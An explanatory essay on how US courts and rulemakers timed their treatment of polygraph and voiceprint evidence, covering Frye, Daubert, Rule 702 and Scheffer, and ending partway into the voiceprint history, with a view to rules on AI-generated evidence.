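# How evidence law timed its response to polygraphs, voiceprints and DNA, and what that suggests for AI rules

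## How courts and rulemakers decide whether a new technique counts as evidence

Evidence law determines what a jury, or a judge sitting without one, may consider in deciding a case. Most of it deals with ordinary witnesses and documents, but a smaller part deals with techniques that use a blood stain, a recorded voice or a rise in blood pressure to infer what someone did. American courts have ruled on the polygraph, or lie detector, since the 1920s, on voiceprints (charts of recorded speech that examiners compare to identify a speaker) since the 1960s, and on DNA profiling since the late 1980s. They now face evidence produced by artificial intelligence (AI).

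A judge often has to rule on a new technique before the science is in, because the trial has a date and the studies that would show how often the technique errs may be ten years away. The judge can't avoid the decision by waiting, since keeping the evidence out is also a ruling that hurts one side. *The Death and Transfiguration of Frye* (Friedman, 1994) describes the dilemma. Excluding the evidence may deprive the jury of something that would have helped it find the truth, but admitting it may mislead jurors if it is worthless or worth much less than they suppose. Each side also picks its own experts, so a party can usually find someone to defend a minority view, and the judge who screens the evidence typically knows no more physiology or genetics than the jurors do. Friedman adds that in a young field, the question may not have been open long enough for anyone to say what the majority view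 is.

### Admissibility and weight

Evidence is admissible if the judge lets the jury hear it, and its weight is how persuasive the jury finds it. The party offering the evidence is the proponent, and the party resisting it is the opponent. If a judge admits a laboratory analyst's testimony over the opponent's objection, the opponent can still cross-examine the analyst and call a rival expert, and the jurors can reject all of the testimony.

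Judges can also rule on sufficiency, which is whether all the evidence taken together could support a verdict. Friedman's example is the litigation over Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that families blamed for birth defects. A judge could admit the families' animal studies and still end the case because their evidence as a whole was too weak. A sufficiency ruling doesn't help when a prosecutor has plenty of other evidence. The case then goes to the jury with or without the DNA match, so the judge still has to decide whether to admit the match.

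Judges do little screening of eyewitnesses, since jurors have spent their lives deciding whom to believe. But a judge checks the reliability of expert testimony before the jury hears it, a task known as gatekeeping. In their note to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the federal rule on experts, rulemakers reasoned that jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes further than those methods allow.

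### The general acceptance test

For most of the twentieth century, judges decided whether to admit a new technique by asking what scientists thought of it. The test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of evidence from an early lie detector. The court held that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The test is attractive because judges with no scientific training don't have to evaluate the science, and a technique stays out of court until the people who understand it have had time to examine it.

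*Scientific Evidence and Forensic Science Since Daubert* (Bohan, 2004) reports the standard complaint that defining a technique's "field" narrowly lets in more evidence than defining it broadly. The people who operate and promote lie detectors, some of whom have scientific credentials, generally accept them, but physiologists and psychologists at large never have. Bohan thinks the 1923 court plainly meant the broad definition, since it looked to physiologists and psychologists, but later judges were free to define the field more narrowly.

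The court also did not say how much agreement is enough. Ohio's 1994 rule on experts shows how little can be required. It admits a theory that is "widely accepted". Giannelli (2000), in *New Developments in Scientific Evidence*, explains that the rule's drafters took this phrase from a presidential order under which a substantial minority of experts was enough. Courts also disagree about what the field has to accept. Bernstein (2001), in *Frye, Frye, Again*, found that some courts apply the test only to the expert's general method, while others apply it to the conclusion as well.

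Friedman objects that general acceptance sounds like the standard for judicial notice, under which a judge treats a fact as beyond dispute. In his view, trials are supposed to contain conflicting evidence, and other witnesses' testimony doesn't have to be almost certainly true before a jury may hear it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would "assist the trier of fact". It mentioned neither general acceptance nor reliability. Several federal appeals courts and many states kept applying *Frye* anyway. Others took the omission to mean they could drop it. Ohio's supreme court did so in a 1983 voiceprint case and left trial judges to decide admissibility case by case. For eighteen years, different courts could apply quite different tests to the same technique.

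### The reliability test and Rule 702

The Supreme Court ended the federal split in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), one of the Bendectin cases. All nine justices agreed that the 1975 rules had displaced *Frye*. Two of them would have stopped there and left the replacement to later cases. The majority went on to hold that a trial judge must make sure scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant, and it offered five things to look at:

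- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards exist that control how practitioners use it
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it

Judges apply the list flexibly, and no single factor is decisive. General acceptance remains as the last factor, and Bohan argues that in practice the other four reduce to it. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Court extended gatekeeping to every kind of expert, including engineers and handwriting examiners. It also noted that general acceptance does not help show reliability when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it told appeals courts to overturn rulings on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. An appeals court can therefore uphold opposite rulings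 by two trial judges on the same technique.

The error rate is the factor that matters most in the later history, and it consists of two rates. The false positive rate is how often a method reports a wrong match or, for a lie detector, finds deception in a truthful person. The false negative rate is how often it misses a true match or a lie. Researchers measure both with a validation study, which tests the method on samples whose true answers they already know, under conditions like those of real cases.

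Suppose such a study shows that a method catches 90 percent of true matches and wrongly declares a match for 1 percent of the rest. A declared match is then 90 times more probable if the two samples share a source than if they do not. This figure, called the likelihood ratio, is not the probability that the defendant left the sample. If police ran the method on 1,000 people, one of whom was the source, they would expect about ten wrong matches and at best one right one, so each match would have roughly an 8 percent chance of being correct before anyone considered other evidence. Judges and juries cannot do this calculation without a validation study, because they don't know how often the method declares a false match.

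Rulemakers wrote the reliability test into Rule 702 in 2000 and sharpened the wording in 2023. A qualified expert may now testify if the proponent shows the court that it is "more likely than not" that:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- (b) the expert had enough facts or data to go on
- (c) the principles and methods behind the testimony are reliable
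- (d) the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case

"More likely than not" is the preponderance standard, which means a probability over 50 percent. It had applied all along, but many courts had been treating (b) and (d) as questions of weight for the jury. The proponent has to show only that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. The 2023 note also advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate "where possible". If the opponent does not object, however, the judge need not make any finding of reliability.

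*Daubert* interprets a federal rule, so it does not bind state courts, which try most criminal cases. Friedman guessed in 1994 that most states would follow it. Ten years later, Bohan found that many had, many others had kept *Frye*, and a few, including Maine, had no effective reliability requirement. California's supreme court was still discussing *Frye* in 2018. Bernstein saw decisions under the two tests slowly converging, so the practical difference may be smaller than it appears.

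### Authentication, a much lower bar

Courts assess methods for reliability, but with a photograph, letter or recording they usually ask whether the item is genuine. Showing that it is genuine is called authentication. Under Rule 901, a party offering such an item needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims (*Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, U.S. Code, 2011). Testimony from one witness who knows the item can be enough. The word "claims" leaves room for argument, and *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) begins with the question of which facts need that support. A party who calls a file "a video of the robbery" has more to show than one who calls it "the file from the defendant's phone".

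Rule 702 requires the judge to find that the testimony is more likely reliable than not, while Rule 901 requires only that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. A judge who thinks a recording is probably fake must therefore still find it authenticated if a reasonable jury could disagree. This was tolerable when convincing fakes were hard to make. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes that the committee has drafted but not approved.

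### Who can respond, and how fast

A trial judge's ruling is the quickest response, taking days or months, but it binds no other court. An appeals court's decision comes a year or more after the trial, often several years, but it binds every trial court beneath it. Such precedents are hard to change. Daniel Capra, the law professor who has drafted federal evidence rules since 1996, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that most courts have generally kept following precedent when national scientific bodies published reports criticizing forensic methods.

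A legislature can pass a statute within a single session or ignore the subject for decades. A scientific report commissioned from a body such as the National Academies usually takes a year or more and is not binding, but unlike the other responses, it involves people qualified to examine the data. The committee that drafts evidence rules has no panel of scientists, and when it took up forensic testimony in 2017, it had to convene a symposium to learn about the field.

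A formal rule of evidence binds every federal court and often serves as a model for the states. The Supreme Court issues the rules under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, but committees of judges, practicing lawyers and professors develop them. The Advisory Committee writes the drafts, and the Standing Committee above it approves them for public comment and again for final adoption. Both committees are under the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body.

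The U.S. Courts' *The Rulemaking Process* (2007) gives the usual time for each step, and a shorter page on the judiciary's website, *How the Rulemaking Process Works*, describes the same process. A current example is Furman's (2026) proposal, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, to write the preponderance standard into Rule 104, the general rule on how judges decide admissibility. The U.S. Courts opened that draft for comment in August 2026. The dates from spring 2027 onward assume no delays.

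| Step | Usual time | Rule 104 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends in a written suggestion | Any time | |
| Advisory Committee votes on a draft | At one of its next meetings; it usually meets twice a year | May 7, 2026 |
| Standing Committee approves publication | Soon after that vote | June 2026 |
| Public comment and hearings | Six months | August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027 |
| Advisory Committee reconsiders and approves a final text | One or two months after comments close | Spring 2027 |
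| Standing Committee approves | June | June 2027 |
| Judicial Conference approves | September | September 2027 |
| Supreme Court issues the rule | By May 1 | By May 1, 2028 |
| Congress may reject, change or defer it | At least seven months | Until December 1, 2028 |

If Congress does nothing, the rule takes effect on December 1. The U.S. Courts estimate that the whole process takes two to three years, which looks optimistic. The Rule 104 draft needs more than two years from publication alone, so that estimate leaves only months to study the problem beforehand. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 took six years, even though it changed only a couple of phrases. The Standing Committee can shorten the comment period in an emergency, but a substantial change after the comments can lead to another round of them. The Advisory Committee can also stop the process, as it did in May 2026 when it sent its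 draft Rule 707 on AI output back for further study.

Correcting a rule requires the same steps as adopting it. That is one reason the 2023 amendment's drafters refused to attach detailed scientific standards for forensic disciplines. They feared that the science would change and the text would become outdated.

### Premature and settled

Acceptance is premature when courts admit a technique before studies exist that can show how often it errs. Exclusion is premature when they bar a technique, or continue to bar it, even though the evidence then available supports admitting it. A technique's treatment is settled once most courts admit or exclude it without a new hearing on its reliability. *Kumho Tire* expressly lets judges skip that hearing when they can properly take a method's reliability for granted.

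Courts can treat a technique as settled even if it has not been validated. Giannelli notes that courts had routinely accepted firearms identification, the matching of bullets to guns, since the 1930s, and that a 1995 California case brought one of the first challenges in half a century. Courts had also routinely admitted bitemark comparison until Mississippi's supreme court observed in 1997 that experts could not agree on how many points had to match.

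Each of these labels depends on what a diligent court could have found in the year of the ruling: which studies researchers had published, what kind of samples they had used, and what objections critics had put in print. How the technique later turned out doesn't matter. A judge who admitted an untested method acted prematurely even if later tests vindicated it. Excluding a method with no studies behind it was not an error of timing merely because good studies appeared ten years later.

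Judging a ruling by what was known at the time is harder than judging it in hindsight, partly because a trial record contains only what the parties chose to put in it. Bohan reports that in trials that ended in wrongful convictions, the defense had commonly called no forensic expert. Some of those juries heard that a microscope could tie a hair to one person, a claim the scientific literature had long rejected. A ruling that admitted such testimony may look reasonable on the trial record even if it was indefensible given the journals of the same year, so the journals are the relevant record for judging its timing.

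## The polygraph: excluded in 1923 and still mostly excluded

The lie detector in *Frye* was a blood-pressure cuff operated by William Marston, a psychologist and lawyer who later created Wonder Woman. The court's opinion never names him. *On Evidence* (Lepore, 2015) reconstructs his part in the case from court files, letters and university records.

### The Frye case

In November 1920, someone shot Robert Brown, a wealthy Washington doctor, in his house. The following summer, police got a confession from James Frye, whom they had arrested for an unrelated robbery. Frye then took it back, saying that a detective and an acquaintance had talked him into confessing by promising that the robbery charge would be dropped and that he would get a share of the $1,000 reward. He also claimed an alibi, but his lawyers concentrated on persuading the jury that the confession was false, and in June 1922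 they brought Marston to the jail to test Frye.

Marston measured systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure during each heartbeat) while he asked questions. He theorized that telling the truth takes no effort, while a liar struggles to control the fear of detection. He expected a truthful person's pressure to start high from nerves and then fall, and a liar's to climb as the questions got closer to what he was hiding. Marston concluded that Frye was telling the truth.

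All his supporting results came from his own tests. In 1917 he tested twenty criminal defendants in Boston and reported that later evidence had confirmed his judgment every time. In an army experiment with a staged theft, he classified 34 of 35 suspects correctly from their charts alone, while the officers who questioned them got 26 right. But he also tested eighteen messengers in a Washington office building after a real theft, and the test failed. He never published that result. The psychologists who oversaw his wartime work disagreed about whether to trust him.

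At trial, the defense offered to have Marston testify about the jail examination, test Frye again on the testimony he had just given, or at least explain his qualifications. Judge Walter McCoy refused each offer. He said the jury had to decide whether Frye was telling the truth in July, not whether he had told it in June, and that jurors could judge a witness for themselves. McCoy admitted that he had spent about five minutes on Marston's papers and planned to read them after his vacation. Even so, he noticed a real flaw. Marston had counted a judge's later decision in one case as confirmation of the test, but McCoy could not tell whether that judge had relied on the test itself or on other information. The jury took less than an hour to convict Frye of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life.

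The D.C. Circuit affirmed in December 1923 in a 669-word opinion that cites no precedent or scientific literature. The court held that the test had "not yet" gained enough recognition among physiologists and psychologists. The word "yet" left open the possibility that courts would admit a better-tested version later.

Lepore found that both of Frye's lawyers were students in Marston's evening course on legal psychology. Marston told John Henry Wigmore, the leading evidence scholar of the time, that the lawyers had expected to lose at trial and wanted a Supreme Court precedent. On appeal they dropped every argument unrelated to the lie detector. Frye criticized that choice in a 1945 petition for clemency, six years after he left prison on parole. Lepore also found that federal agents arrested Marston for fraud in March 1923, less than a week after the lawyers filed the appeal. Prosecutors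 dropped the charges in January 1924, a month after the ruling.

Lepore suggests that the arrest may explain why the judges wrote so little. This is a reasonable guess, since the Washington papers had covered the arrest, but there is no record of what the judges thought, and McCoy had rejected the test months before the indictment. The prosecution also had a good argument unrelated to the scandal, which was that nobody except Marston seemed to know whether he could detect lies.

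The exclusion was right on the evidence available in 1923. No independent researcher had validated the test, and specialists remained divided for years. The law professor C.T. McCormick asked 88 psychologists whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and jurors to consider, and published the results in 1927. Of the 38 who answered, 18 said yes, 13 said no and 7 were doubtful. Edwin Boring of Harvard attributed Marston's success more to Marston himself than to his tests.

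### From one ruling to a general test

Courts seldom cited the opinion at first, and mostly in other cases about lie detectors. Wisconsin's supreme court followed it in 1933, and other state appeals courts did the same in the 1940s. Trial judges were less consistent. In 1938 a New York judge admitted a test after its inventor, a Jesuit psychologist, testified that it was 100 percent accurate.

The few sentences in *Frye* about a blood-pressure cuff became a general test only in the 1960s and 1970s, when prosecutors began to offer many new forensic techniques and judges needed a way to sort them. In 1979, Kansas's supreme court wrote that practically every court to consider the question had adopted the test. Lepore reports a count of more than 600 citations to *Frye* between 1932 and 1988.

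In the early 1920s John Larson, who worked with the Berkeley police, built a machine that recorded breathing as well as blood pressure. Leonarde Keeler added a measure of the skin's electrical response in the 1930s. In 1975 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, acknowledged that Marston's device was an unsophisticated precursor of the modern polygraph, but it still excluded modern polygraph evidence for lack of general acceptance.

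### How an examination works

A polygraph charts palm sweat, blood pressure, breathing and sometimes blood flow in a fingertip, according to Hyatt (1998) in *Developments in the Law of Scientific Evidence*. An examiner chooses the questions and interprets the chart, and Hyatt writes that everyone agrees the examiner matters more than the machine.

In criminal cases, examiners mostly use the comparison question technique, which courts often call the control question technique. The examiner starts with a long interview and goes over all the questions in advance. Some are relevant questions about the crime, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Others are comparison questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" Nearly everyone has done something like this, but the examiner leads the subject to deny it. The technique assumes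 that a truthful person will worry more about the comparison questions and a guilty person more about the relevant ones.

The examiner then goes through the list, usually at least three times, and compares the response to each relevant question with the response to a nearby comparison question. Under a common scoring system, the examiner scores each comparison from −3 (a much stronger response to the relevant question) to +3 (a much stronger response to the comparison question), then adds up the scores across questions, body measurements and charts. A total of +6 or more counts as truthful, −6 or less as deceptive, and anything between as inconclusive.

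No known bodily response occurs only when people lie. Fear, anger and mental effort also make people sweat and raise their blood pressure. An innocent suspect who knows the police think he robbed a safe may well react more to a question about the safe than to a comparison question about his childhood. He then fails, even though the machine has measured his responses correctly. A guilty person can try to pass by biting his tongue during the comparison questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the main scientific review of the technique, found that a variety of psychological and physiological processes can affect the results. Better sensors would not fix this, because the weak step is inferring a lie from the response.

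### Courts that let it in

The most common exception requires the parties to agree. In *State v. Valdez* (1962), Arizona's supreme court allowed polygraph results if the prosecutor, the defendant and defense counsel had signed an agreement. The judge could still exclude the evidence, and the opponent could cross-examine the examiner about training, test conditions and possible error. The judge also had to tell the jury that the result did not prove any element of the crime.

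An agreement to admit polygraph results makes the procedure fairer, since both sides accept the risk before they know the result, but it doesn't make the test more accurate. In 1987, Oregon's supreme court refused to admit results even when both sides had agreed.

New Mexico went further. In 1974 its supreme court still required an agreement and no objection at trial. It dropped both requirements in *State v. Dorsey* (1975), which left the examiner's qualifications and the reliability of the test as the main questions. Its later rule, 11-707, turned this into a detailed procedure. According to Shniderman (2012), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, the rule requires:

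- a qualified examiner, and a subject fit to take the test
- at least two relevant questions and three charts
- an audio or video recording of the interview and the test
- thirty days' notice to the other side, with a list of every earlier polygraph the subject has taken

The rule does not require anyone to take a polygraph. But if a witness wants to use polygraph results, the court can order a second test for good cause, and a witness who refuses it cannot use the first. The state's supreme court held in 2004 that the control question technique met the *Daubert* standard, a year after the National Research Council published its much less favorable review.

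The federal courts moved more cautiously. In *United States v. Piccinonna* (1989), the Eleventh Circuit abandoned its automatic ban. It allowed polygraph evidence when both sides agreed to it, and also to support or attack a witness's testimony if the other side had notice and a chance to run its own test. Trial judges could still exclude it. After *Daubert*, the Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits also gave up automatic exclusion, and in 1995 federal trial judges in Arizona and New Mexico found particular tests reliable enough to admit.

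Few others did. When the Ninth Circuit sent *United States v. Cordoba* back for a *Daubert* hearing, the trial judge found that the polygraph had no known error rate in real cases, no controlling standards and no general acceptance for courtroom use. The Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling in 1999. Once the automatic bans ended, defendants could get a hearing, but they usually lost it.

### The categorical bans and Scheffer

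Some lawmakers wanted to avoid the hearings altogether. In 1983, California's legislature passed section 351.1 of the Evidence Code, which bars polygraph results and examiners' opinions from criminal cases unless all parties agree. Military Rule of Evidence 707, which the President issued in 1991, has no such exception. It bars the results, the examiner's opinion, and any mention that someone took, refused or offered to take a test. (The draft federal Rule 707 on AI output is unrelated.) Statements made during a test remain admissible, so a court-martial can hear a confession made to the examiner.

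Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an undercover informant for Air Force drug investigators, challenged the military ban. The investigators had asked him for a urine sample and a polygraph. The polygraph examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs since joining the Air Force, but the laboratory found methamphetamine in his urine. Scheffer told the court-martial that he had not knowingly taken any and tried to introduce the polygraph as support, but the judge refused to admit it. The military's highest court then held that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defense.

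In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Thomas wrote that rulemakers may exclude defense evidence unless their rule is arbitrary or disproportionate to its purpose. He concluded that this rule was neither, because scientists were deeply divided about the polygraph. He cited accuracy estimates ranging from 87 percent to little better than a coin toss.

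Thomas added that polygraph evidence would diminish the jury's role in judging whether witnesses were truthful. Only three justices joined him on that point. Justice Kennedy, writing for himself and three others, accepted the ban but called the jury argument "tired" and doubted that a blanket exclusion was wise. He also saw a tension between the government's attack on polygraphs in this case and its heavy use of them elsewhere. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the ban unconstitutional. He agreed with Kennedy about the jury, so five of the nine justices rejected the jury argument.

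Lower courts have often overlooked this. Bellin (2008), in *The Significance (If Any) for the Federal Criminal Justice System of Advances*, lists several appeals courts that quoted the jury passage as the Supreme Court's view, including one that called it the majority opinion. The holding in *Scheffer* permits a categorical ban but does not require one, so New Mexico can keep its rule.

As of 2012, Shniderman counted 29 states that excluded polygraph results in all circumstances, 15 that admitted them by agreement, and only one, New Mexico, that admitted them routinely. A few states may have changed their rules since, but the overall position in 2026 is much the same. *Scheffer* still stands, the military and California bans remain in force, and the Federal Rules of Evidence contain no rule on polygraphs. A federal defendant outside the military can usually ask for a hearing, but is unlikely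 to succeed.

### What the 2003 review found

The National Research Council did its review because the Energy Department was using polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. The council found 57 studies that met its minimum standards. Most were laboratory experiments in which volunteers committed a mock crime and then denied it, with little to lose if they failed. The council called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

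The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. This index is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect test. It differs from the percentage of correct results, which also depends on where the examiner sets the cutoff. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, with the middle half between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven sets of data from real investigations had a median of 0.89.

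The field figure is probably too high. In a real investigation, researchers often learn who was lying only because someone confessed, and suspects tend to confess after they fail the test and an interrogator presses them. A guilty person who passes is released and never enters the data, and an innocent person who fails but keeps denying the crime usually doesn't either, so the figure leaves out many of the polygraph's errors.

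Still, the polygraph did much better than chance in tests about a specific event, at least with subjects who had not learned to beat it. The reviewers' real objection was to screening. They imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an index of 0.90, which they thought was more than screening could achieve. The National Research Council worked out the results for two cutoffs:

| | Cutoff set to catch most spies | Cutoff set to spare innocent employees |
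|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first cutoff, 1,606 people fail, and only 8 of them, about one in 200, are spies. The agency would have to investigate 16 percent of its staff and would still miss two spies. The second cutoff produces a manageable number of false accusations, but most of the spies pass.

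### Why a trial is different

These figures look damning mainly because spies are so rare. A criminal defendant is more likely to be guilty than a random employee is to be a spy, because the police and prosecutors have usually collected other evidence against him by the time of trial.

At the first cutoff, 80 percent of liars and 16 percent of truthful people fail, so a liar is five times as likely to fail as a truthful person. If the other evidence puts the probability that a defendant's denial is a lie at 50 percent, a failed test would raise it to about 83 percent. In the screening example, the probability that a person who failed was lying was half a percent.

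The defense usually wants to use a passed test, so that calculation matters more. With this cutoff, 84 percent of truthful people and 20 percent of liars pass. If the rest of the evidence makes guilt 90 percent probable, a pass lowers that to about 68 percent. Some jurors would find a reasonable doubt there, so a court can't dismiss the evidence as trivial.

But the defense also controls what the jury sees. A guilty defendant could take the test privately three times and disclose only a pass. If the attempts were independent, his chance of passing at least once would be 49 percent instead of 20, and a pass would be worth less than half as much as evidence. Repeat tests of the same person probably aren't fully independent, so the real effect may be smaller. This is why New Mexico's requirement to list all earlier tests is useful.

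Screening examiners also ask broader questions, such as whether someone has ever mishandled secrets. A criminal examiner can ask about one shooting on one night, which is closer to what the studies tested. But nobody knows how well results from volunteers apply to someone facing life in prison. The review therefore makes a strong case against mass screening and a weaker one against admission at trial, which was outside its scope.

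### Was the exclusion premature?

Shniderman argues for admitting polygraph evidence mostly by comparing it with other forensic evidence. Courts have complained that polygraph examiners have little training, that the technique's basis is unproven and that its error rate outside the laboratory is unknown. He points out that courts were admitting fingerprints, handwriting comparison and bitemarks with the same defects or worse. Fingerprint examiners told juries that their method never erred, although the first empirical studies of their accuracy appeared only in 2011. In tests of bitemark analysis, an average of 63.5 percent of examiners declared a false match.

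Shniderman also challenges the fear that jurors would treat the polygraph as infallible. In one experiment he cites, 71.9 percent of participants voted to convict after reading that the defendant had failed a polygraph, 70.0 percent after reading nothing about one, and 59.1 percent after reading that he had passed. The differences were not statistically significant. When examiners overstate their findings, Shniderman would have them testify in probabilities and leave the conclusion to the jury. He suspects that courts were really reacting to the fact that mostly defendants were offering the evidence.

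The comparison shows that courts were inconsistent, but not whether they should have excluded bitemarks or admitted polygraphs. A judge who learned that most bitemark examiners had declared false matches had a good reason to exclude bitemarks, but no new reason to admit polygraphs. Polygraph proponents still needed validation under realistic conditions, and eighty years after *Frye* the National Research Council found little of it. Judges who excluded polygraphs after a hearing, even in the 1990s, were therefore not premature.

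The categorical bans are harder to defend. By 2003 there was decent evidence that tests about a specific event could distinguish liars from truthful people much better than chance, and New Mexico had shown that a court could control the worst abuses. A defendant who has passed a recorded test, disclosed all his earlier ones and agreed to take another has a reasonable claim to a hearing. Refusing him one outright is probably the part of the polygraph's exclusion that came too early or lasted too long, if any part did.

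### Would an accurate lie detector get in?

Better science might not be enough to get lie detector evidence admitted. Bellin considers a hypothetical lie detector that clearly satisfies Rule 702, and he thinks most of the traditional objections to it would fail. Judges could no longer call the evidence misleading if they had just found it reliable, and no federal rule makes the jury the only permitted judge of truthfulness.

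In his view, the serious obstacle is hearsay, the rule against using a statement made outside the trial to prove that what it asserts is true. Suppose an arson defendant says during a test that he did not set the fire, and an expert would testify that he was truthful. The expert's opinion is useless to the jury without the denial, and the denial is hearsay. But the prosecution may use a defendant's own statements against him, so a court could admit a guilty defendant's failed test while excluding an innocent defendant's passed one.

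Edward Imwinkelried and James McCall disagree, arguing that the subject's answers are part of the examination and that experts may in any case rely on material the jury could not otherwise hear. Bellin finds this unconvincing and would instead apply Rule 807, a rarely used exception for especially trustworthy hearsay. That would admit some tests, but only after another argument about reliability.

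Some evidence suggests that accuracy was never the courts' only concern. Canada's Supreme Court excluded polygraph evidence in 1987 under the ordinary rules about witnesses, and said that even a significant rate of error would not by itself have been sufficient ground for excluding it. In the Oregon case of the same year, Justice Hans Linde doubted that the unease about lie detectors would disappear if their accuracy were beyond question, and thought it might get worse.

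Bellin expected brain scans to provide the test case soon. Functional MRI tracks blood flow in the brain, and companies were already selling it as a lie detector. But when a defendant offered such a scan in *United States v. Semrau* (2010), the magistrate judge found that the method had no known error rate outside the laboratory and was not generally accepted. Because the scans failed on reliability, the court did not have to decide whether to admit evidence from a lie detector that works.

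### Use outside court

Polygraphs remained in use outside trials. Police use them to narrow down suspects and prompt confessions. Private employers used them to screen job applicants and investigate theft, with none of the safeguards of a trial. *Lie Detector Roulette* (Mother Jones, 2002) cites Senate testimony that 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing a test. That figure must be an estimate, since nobody could have checked so many results.

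Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stops most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests. It has exceptions for some security and drug companies and for certain theft investigations, and it exempts government employers entirely. Mother Jones reported that by 2002, 62 percent of police departments tested job applicants, up from 19 percent in 1964, and that the federal government had at least 20 polygraph programs with more than 500 examiners.

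Courts had the least to do with the most heavily criticized use of the polygraph, mass screening. A ruling on admissibility protects a defendant from a bad test at trial, but it doesn't help a job applicant who is turned down for failing one. After the National Research Council's review, Congress told the Energy Department to take the findings into account, and the department narrowed its program but kept testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed expanding the program as an option, along with narrowing it further, funding more research and ending polygraph screening altogether.

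## Voiceprints: admitted before they were validated, then abandoned

Judges mostly kept the polygraph out of trials while they waited for better evidence, but many admitted voiceprints without waiting. Police badly wanted a way to identify recorded speakers, because someone who phones in a bomb threat or a ransom demand often leaves nothing behind but a voice. By 1966 an engineer was telling juries that he could identify speakers from recordings.

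### What examiners compared

A sound spectrograph converts a few seconds of recorded speech into a chart called a spectrogram, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker marks showing stronger sound. Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the machine in the 1940s to study speech, not to identify anyone. Jones (1973), in *Evidence vel non The Non Sense of Voiceprint Identification*, points out that spectrograms therefore show the differences between words more clearly than the differences between speakers.

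*People v. Kelly* (1976), a California Supreme Court decision, describes the usual method of voiceprint comparison. The examiner took a recording of the unknown caller and one of the suspect, picked out short words that occurred in both, such as "the", "me" and "is", and made a spectrogram of each word from each recording. He then compared the spectrograms of the same word by eye, listened to the two voices, and decided whether they matched, though sometimes he gave no opinion.

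The examiner decided how alike two machine-drawn charts had to be to count as a match. Lawrence Kersta, the engineer who introduced the method, testified in one case that he needed at least 16 points of similarity, and elsewhere he said 20. Jones found no explanation for either figure.

### Kersta's 99 percent

In 1962 Kersta, who worked at Bell, reported in the journal *Nature* that people comparing spectrograms had identified speakers with more than 99 percent accuracy. According to the Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research*, a report on later experiments, his first observers received spectrograms from several speakers and grouped the ones they thought came from the same person. Every spectrogram in that task came from a speaker in the set, but an examiner with a ransom tape can't assume that the police have ever recorded the caller.

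In court, Kersta relied on tests with 123 Bell employees, in which he said he had been right 99.65 percent of the time. Two other groups, which published tests in 1967 and 1968, found much higher error rates. In the 1968 tests, Kenneth Stevens and colleagues gave reference charts for eight speakers to observers with very little training, then mixed in charts from strangers. The observers wrongly accepted a stranger as one of the eight in 31 to 47 percent of the trials involving strangers, compared with 6 to 8 percent when they listened to the recordings instead.

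Kersta also said that everyone's voiceprint was as unique as a fingerprint. The comparison was wrong, though it was good publicity and television dramas such as *Hawaii Five-O* picked it up. A fingerprint is a direct impression of skin ridges that form before birth and stay the same for life, whereas a spectrogram records a sound, which depends only indirectly on the speaker's anatomy and also varies with mood, speed and the surrounding words. Forensic voice comparison, as Morrison and Thompson (2017) use the term in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, has to cope with differences within each speaker as well as between speakers. Even someone who tries to repeat something exactly will almost inevitably produce measurably different sounds.

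A poor telephone line also changes the pattern in a spectrogram, whereas a smudge only hides part of a fingerprint. Voiceprint identification can work only if one person's voice varies less than voices differ between people, and nobody in the 1960s knew how to measure either kind of variation properly.

### The first rulings

Kersta retired from Bell in April 1966 to make and sell voiceprint machines and run his own laboratory. A court in White Plains, New York, accepted him as an expert. In the first trial that allowed spectrograms, the jurors couldn't agree on how much weight to give them.

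The military's highest court gave voiceprints their first appellate approval in 1967, in a case about obscene phone calls. The court did not ask whether scientists accepted the method. It reasoned that the members of the court-martial could listen to the tapes and work out Kersta's margin of error for themselves. But by listening to two tapes, they could at most decide whether they agreed with Kersta, not learn how often he was wrong. That same year, New Jersey's supreme court asked for more than "the bare opinion of one man".

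The California Court of Appeal was the first to examine the method thoroughly, in *People v. King* (1968). CBS had broadcast a documentary about the 1965 riots in the Watts area of Los Angeles, in which a young man whose face was not visible talked about his part in the burnings. The police suspected Edward King, who was carrying a CBS cameraman's business card when they arrested him on a drug charge. They questioned him in a bugged jail room, and Kersta matched the recording to the film. The two had so few whole words in common that Kersta compared fragments such as "ae", "ga" and "bly". The trial judge later said that without the tape "there would be no case".

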